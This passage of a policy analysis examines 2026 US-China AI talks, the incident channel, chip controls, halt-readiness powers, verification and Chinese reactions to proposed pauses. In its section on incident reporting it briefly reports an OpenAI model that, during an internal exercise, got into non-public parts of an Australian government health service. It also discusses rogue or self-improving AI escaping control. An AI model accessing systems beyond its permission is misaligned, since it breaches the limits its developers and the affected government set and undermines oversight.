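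Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a list of outcomes that included the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day.

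*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements: Washington's of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing's of an "AI Dialogue". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue is therefore not specifically about AI that far surpasses humans. The governments can hold talks under different names, but a halt would need one definition of what must stop, and they had not settled on a common name for the subject.

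China's foreign ministry said that, as part of the September agreement, the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The memorandum could help in an AI emergency, since a military commander may be the first to see the effects of an AI-driven attack.

### What happens after a warning

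By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents it would cover, or what either side should do after receiving a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The two governments may have settled some of this in private.

An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it will be to decide what to report. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The incident crossed a border and involved a government's computers, but it did no known harm and had nothing to do with China. Washington would probably not have to report it if the channel covers only threats to American or Chinese national security, but would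 have to if the channel covers every escape from a test environment.

The incidents most relevant to a halt might harm no one outside the company involved. For example, a model in a company's laboratory might begin to improve itself much faster than its developers expected. The company would know first, and Washington could warn Beijing only if the company reported it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system had no role for private companies. For the channel to carry such warnings, both governments would have to require their companies to report these events quickly.

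A warning could still be valuable in a crisis. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players disagreed about how to respond because they could not tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack. As an illustration, suppose that AI agents from China break into American computers, and Washington thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that China would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and would pass off 30% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. If a warning came, the chance that the incident was an accident would rise to

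0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

If no warning came, the chance would fall to 22%. A channel therefore also makes silence look suspicious, even when it only means that nobody answered the phone. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. And if China sent false warnings as often as true ones, Washington would learn nothing from a warning.

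Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He said the channel requires only that both countries accept that they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other first.

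The United States and the Soviet Union built a similar channel in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes their round-the-clock Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a frequent model for the AI channel. The centres also came to carry the routine notices that arms control treaties required, such as notices of missile launches. The United States and China might likewise start with accidents and later use the AI channel to declare large training runs or give notice that a trigger had occurred. But the nuclear centres began carrying routine notices because Washington and Moscow had agreed to treaties that required them.

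### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of AI. He also expected them to set up the direct line for incidents. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed testing methods, so this part of the agenda may have come more from the US than from China. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

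Exchanging test methods would help with one part of halt readiness, agreeing on when a trigger has been met. If the trigger depends on what a model can do, both countries need to measure that ability in the same way, or one might declare an emergency while the other sees none. Testing can't replace verification, because a government can test only the models it has access to and would miss one trained in secret. Each side could also share its methods but withhold its results.

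Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He left its scope unclear, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

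This promise limits how armed forces use AI but leaves developers free to make it more capable. It is also harder to check than a halt, because inspectors could hardly tell whether an officer had approved a strike or only watched the software choose it. Both presidents could accept the promise easily because it matched what they already wanted to do and keeping it would not weaken either country's position in the race.

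Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he repeated his opposition to global rules that would control AI. In the remarks reported by AsiaOne and BigGo Finance, neither he nor Bessent described a separate session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised for November, so it is unclear whether officials went further than the presidents did.

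### Chip controls during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

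Washington's policy in November looked much like what McGuire had recommended before the May summit: narrow talks about safety, no bargaining over export controls, and tighter controls, especially on rented chips. It was milder than his plan because China could still buy the H200. The administration has not said it shares his aim of an eventual agreement on limits, and the same controls would also suit a government that only wanted to win the AI race.

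The chip controls do not depend on how China behaves in the race, so China would not get better chips by promising to stop training frontier models, at least under the terms announced so far. An official who wanted a mutual halt could offer to relax the controls in return for one, but an official who feared that China would break the agreement would want to keep them, because extra chips would help China if it did.

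The new restrictions help with halt readiness in one way. To enforce them, the government has to know which data centres outside China hold advanced American chips and who is renting them, and inspectors would need the same information during a halt. This supports Barnett and Scher's claim that some of the tools needed for a halt also serve ordinary security aims, since officials are building this one to stay ahead of China. The tool would not show them where Chinese-made chips are or what any Chinese data centre is doing.

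### Powers over American companies

In June the government used export control law to stop Anthropic from offering two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a couple of weeks. That law governs which technology may go abroad and, in some cases, which foreigners may use it inside the United States. The government can therefore use it to keep a model from many of its users, but Congress did not write it to stop an American company from training the next model at home.

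| Measure | Could it stop training? | Does it depend on China's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| June block on two Anthropic models | No, it limited access to finished models | No |
| September accord with AI companies | No, the companies promised audits and internal controls | No |
| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it covers training runs as well as running models | It would reach only American developers |
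| Chip controls | They can slow Chinese training | China cannot lift them by slowing down |

Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, also takes effect only after training. It gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before everyone can use the model, but the company can meanwhile train a successor. The difference between delaying release and limiting training matters to security officials because a delayed release does little to reduce the United States' lead. American intelligence agencies could even keep using a model before its public release.

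The most damaging objection to halt readiness is that Washington would use its powers without waiting for China, and the June episode is the closest thing to evidence on it. A hawk can point out that the government acted against an American company while no Chinese company had to do anything. But officials lifted the block within weeks, whereas the nuclear testing moratorium of 1992 long outlasted its term. Even if Anthropic and every other American AI company had stopped all work for those two weeks, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by only half a month. The block was short and covered only the use of two models, so it is weak evidence of how long a general stop to training would last.

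The administration also reportedly delayed an executive order on AI because of competition with China. If so, officials were judging even domestic rules by their effect on the race, and they would resist a halt to training much more strongly.

The effect of the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on what it allowed the government to stop. A power to shut down a model that had escaped its developers' control would help in an emergency but would not affect training. A power to suspend training runs would be part of halt readiness, and the part that worries security officials most, because Washington could use it alone. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

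Congress could reduce the worry by creating two separate powers instead of a single switch. The first would let an agency quickly stop one dangerous model or training run, for a few weeks at most, whatever China was doing. The June block resembles this power. The second would let the president stop all frontier development, but only after confirming that China was stopping too. With both, the government could respond to an accident at one company without gaining the power to halt the whole US industry while China continued. A hawk might still object that an agency could use the first power on one company after another, so the law would have to limit how many orders could be in force at once.

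### Money for verification

Spending on verification would be stronger evidence of acceptance than talks are. A government might hold talks only to keep a summit friendly, but it would have less reason to pay engineers to build a monitoring device that China could also inspect. The topics Bessent listed in his November speech did not include such a project.

Some spending that would help prepare for a halt may be budgeted for other purposes. The Commerce Department needs staff and software to trace chips, and intelligence agencies pay for satellites and analysts to watch Chinese data centres. Officials can justify all of that as competition with China. Equipment that lets each country confirm what the other's chips are doing, without revealing code or models, is harder to fund on those grounds because its main purpose is to support an agreement. Some of the work could also be secret, so its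 absence from the public budget would not prove that nobody was doing it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hold it back. One subject could be how to monitor a data centre. The two governments could start with ordinary commercial chips and models that are already public, so neither would have to show the other its newest systems.

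Funding verification research would not show that officials accept a halt either. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests, even though the government had spent years funding a substitute for them. Officials could likewise fund verification research to keep their options open and later vote against a halt.

### Other reasons to agree

The agreements with China rule out one strong version of the security officials' position, that Washington should make no deal on AI with Beijing. US officials accepted mutual obligations on incidents and on the military use of AI, even though three US agencies had accused Chinese companies of theft only weeks before the September summit. But they could have accepted all of these obligations while intending to race as fast as possible, since even a country that never plans to stop wants to know, for example, whether an attack on its computers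 was an accident.

Trade also gave both governments a reason to keep the talks going. Alongside the AI dialogue, they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and agreed to discuss lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent presented all of these as parts of a more constructive relationship. An incident channel is easy to add to such a package. Bessent also said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined the one between their countries, so the AI talks might not survive a quarrel between the two men or a new president.

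The Treasury secretary led the American side, and his main counterpart was the official who runs China's economic policy, so their agreement is weak evidence of what American generals and intelligence chiefs think. The generals and intelligence chiefs might have approved of the channel because it could prevent a war, or they might have had no reason to object because it did not restrict American AI development.

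Trump has distinguished between talking with Xi about AI and governing it with him. On 29 September, four days after their summit ended, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The two are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies. If American officials proposed a joint test of monitoring equipment there, they would stay within Trump's position, but they would also be taking the first step that has little purpose unless the two countries might one day agree to limit AI.

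## Chinese responses: is the offer seen as mutual in Beijing?

A halt that binds China needs China's consent, but Washington had not publicly offered a halt by early December 2026. Chinese officials and scholars were instead reacting to proposals from American companies, especially Amodei's September essay, which paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

### What the ministries said

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the essay on 14 September. He said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the reported remarks, he did not say whether China would slow down if America did.

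The commerce ministry made its remark about American "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. The remark was about the American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and was not a reply to Amodei, as Stan presented it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said in the same statement that China would take countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation, but was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI as an equal.

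### What commentators said

A harsher editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it treated that risk as real.

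The Global Times then interviewed three Chinese experts, and People's Daily reprinted the report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, found Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei sought China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain political importance and higher valuations by making AI sound dangerous, but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

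These are personal opinions, but a state newspaper chose to print them, so they are better evidence of what Beijing is happy for foreigners to read than of what Chinese experts generally think. In Washington, Sacks had raised the same suspicion about the companies' motives.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that the Americans would slow down at all. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Anthropic later delayed training, but this is only slight evidence against his prediction because the delay probably had little effect.

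In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied Anthropic's June report more closely. They recognised that the proposed pause was conditional and that both the United States and China would have to join. They also noted that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing three days before publishing the report.

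Their main doubts were practical. Companies can train AI in secret, thousands of smaller developers would be hard to cover, and several generations of new models would appear while diplomats negotiated. They also wrote that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", which would apply to China as much as to America. But much of their criticism was aimed at agreements among companies, and it leaves room for an agreement that governments enforce.

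The Fudan researchers also gave a reason to distrust American compliance. On 1 May the US defence department announced agreements with eight technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. The researchers thought this was moving leading AI work where outsiders could not see it. American officials who worry about secret Chinese training runs can expect Chinese officials to have the same worry about the United States.

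### Frozen in second place

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, expressed the central complaint by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it the best chips. Amodei had written that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. In another analysis, Fudan University noted that on 14 May, three weeks before asking for the option of a joint pause, Anthropic had called on the United States to slow China's AI development.

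A halt to training would keep China's models as far behind American ones as they were when the halt began. If the halt did not cover data centres, China could fall further behind in computing power. Chan (2026) testified to the House Select Committee on China that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or $18 billion a year. That compares four companies with one, but if such a gap persisted through a halt, American companies would resume training with many more chips than Chinese companies.

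A halt of several years could also help China catch up on hardware if it let chip factories keep running. Chan reported that Chinese chipmakers hoped to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one to two years. He thought American export controls might speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

Each side therefore has a reason to want the halt to cover more than training. China would want limits on new American data centres, and the United States would want limits on Chinese chipmaking. Capping each side's total computing power would meet both concerns. But the two governments would have to agree on the caps, and China would probably resist a cap well below America's.

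Washington could instead let China buy more chips for data centres that inspectors monitored. China could run existing models on these chips, so it would benefit economically from a halt as well as being restricted by it. The United States would risk China expelling the inspectors and keeping the chips. Limiting the connections between the chips would make them less useful for training at first, but China could remove those limits once it broke the agreement.

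### Why China might still want a halt

Stopping in second place may suit China better than losing a race, as the earlier payoffs showed, but only if Beijing expects to fall further behind.

Chinese commentary suggests otherwise. Qi's article cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the same figure as a reason China would not agree to slow down. Chinese leaders will act on how large they believe the gap is, even though a small difference in scores can take months to close. CAISI put the lag at about eight months in the spring.

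Fear of American models might move Chinese officials more. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. A halt would not remove those two models, but it would stop American companies from training stronger ones.

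The first of Chen's six risks is that AI threatens China's political system, because hostile groups can use it to spread rumours cheaply. This gives some support to Amodei's belief that the Communist Party will limit AI to protect itself, though the party could deal with rumours just by controlling what the public sees.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called AI a "strategic battleground" among major powers and wanted more research on chips and software. He did not conclude that China should slow down. American security officials often reason the same way, treating a rival's dangerous models as a reason to build better ones at home.

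### What China is trying to build

How much China would give up in a halt depends partly on what it wants from AI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, rather than to build AGI. The national "AI Plus" plan sets out this goal of wider use, and Chinese companies are especially keen to put AI into robots and vehicles.

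If Chan is right, a halt that let existing models keep running would hurt China less than it would hurt American companies that are betting on AGI. China could go on installing AI in factories for years without training a better model. But a government that does not expect superintelligence also has less reason to fear it, and so less reason to open its data centres to inspectors.

Several facts make Chan's evidence less reassuring to an American official. He acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's armed forces and security agencies want AI for attack as well as defence. He also says Chinese companies focus on efficiency and practical uses partly because they lack chips and money. Their priorities could change if they got more of either.

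A plan to apply AI can also include work at the frontier. According to the translator David Cowhig (2026), AI Plus includes foundation models for science and automated research and development. Automating research in general could help Chinese companies automate AI research too. McGuire believes that China refuses limits because it thinks it can catch up, which suggests that it is interested in the race.

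China's open-source strategy would complicate a halt, whatever the strategy's aim. Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Once a company publishes a model's weights, developers anywhere can continue training it, and neither Beijing nor Washington can recall the copies. Both governments would have to decide whether modifying a published model broke the halt.

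### Chinese plans for losing control

Chinese official texts increasingly discuss the risk of AI escaping human control. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read this version as showing growing concern about loss of control. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at a Shanghai AI laboratory, wrote that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the "long-term survival of humanity".

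The TC260 committee released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the day Guo answered the question about Amodei. In the preface, the committee says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to foresee and control it. Favaro and Clark had raised the same worry at Anthropic in June. But in its principles, the committee also calls promoting AI development the "first priority".

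| Official source | Danger described | Response proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry, March 2026 | Military technology running out of control | Human control of all relevant weapons |
| Xi, July 2026 | AI escaping human control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Chen, September 2026 | Political subversion, cyberattacks and spying | A supervision platform, early warning and new laws |
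| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI improving itself beyond human control | Grading of risks, supervised testing and safety guidelines |

Xi's words come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and the defence ministry's from Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). None of these reported statements proposes halting frontier AI development, verifying a halt or admitting foreign inspectors. No section heading in Framework 3.0 covers those subjects either.

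Xi's call for emergency response comes closest to halt readiness. An emergency system might include the power to shut down a dangerous model or even suspend training, but the quoted passage mentions neither power. It also does not specify who would give the order or whether China would tell other countries.

Framework 3.0 would not compel a company to stop. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that it is guidance rather than law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick. Chinese developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, but Hajdari reports that the rules do not cover later changes. These reviews, like the American block on two Anthropic models in June, come too late to prevent training.

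China's plans for international governance are also broader than a deal with Washington. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States. A month earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Beijing has accepted a bilateral dialogue on AI, but it might find it awkward to agree with Washington alone on when everyone should stop frontier development.

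### Two readings for an American official

On the hopeful reading, China already accepts much of the reason for a halt. Its president and its main standards committee have warned about losing control of AI, and its commerce ministry offered talks even while denouncing American accusations. Most Chinese objections were to chip controls and the companies' motives. Washington could change the chip controls, and it could avoid the objection about motives by making the offer itself.

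MIRI's memo supports this reading, but MIRI wants a halt and compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate. The statements in it commit China to very little, since a government can want AI "always under human control" and still intend to build the most capable AI in the world.

On the sceptical reading, Chinese leaders talk about control while planning to advance. They put development first, want better chips and promote open-source models. Chinese regulators already review models before release, and Chen wants laws that cover AI research, but none of the reported statements proposes letting foreigners check Chinese laboratories. Nothing in these texts would oblige Beijing to follow if the United States slowed down first. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause but a weaker one against readiness for a mutual halt, because the United States would not have to stop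 until China did.

How far should China's words change an official's mind? As an illustration, suppose the official starts with a 50% chance that China would observe a halt. Suppose also that a government that meant to comply would make speeches like Xi's 90% of the time, and one that meant to cheat would make them 70% of the time. Hearing the speeches should then raise the 50% only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

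In the earlier worked example, that would justify a halt only if the United States could detect a breach and resume quickly. Without that ability, the threshold was 80%.

Letting American inspectors into a large Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence that Beijing means to comply, because a cheater would have more to lose. If a government that meant to comply would admit them 60% of the time and a cheater only 10%, admitting them would raise the probability that Beijing means to comply from 50% to 86%. A refusal would lower it to 31%, though Beijing might only be protecting military secrets. Since China insists on being treated as an equal, Washington would probably have to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre to run this test.
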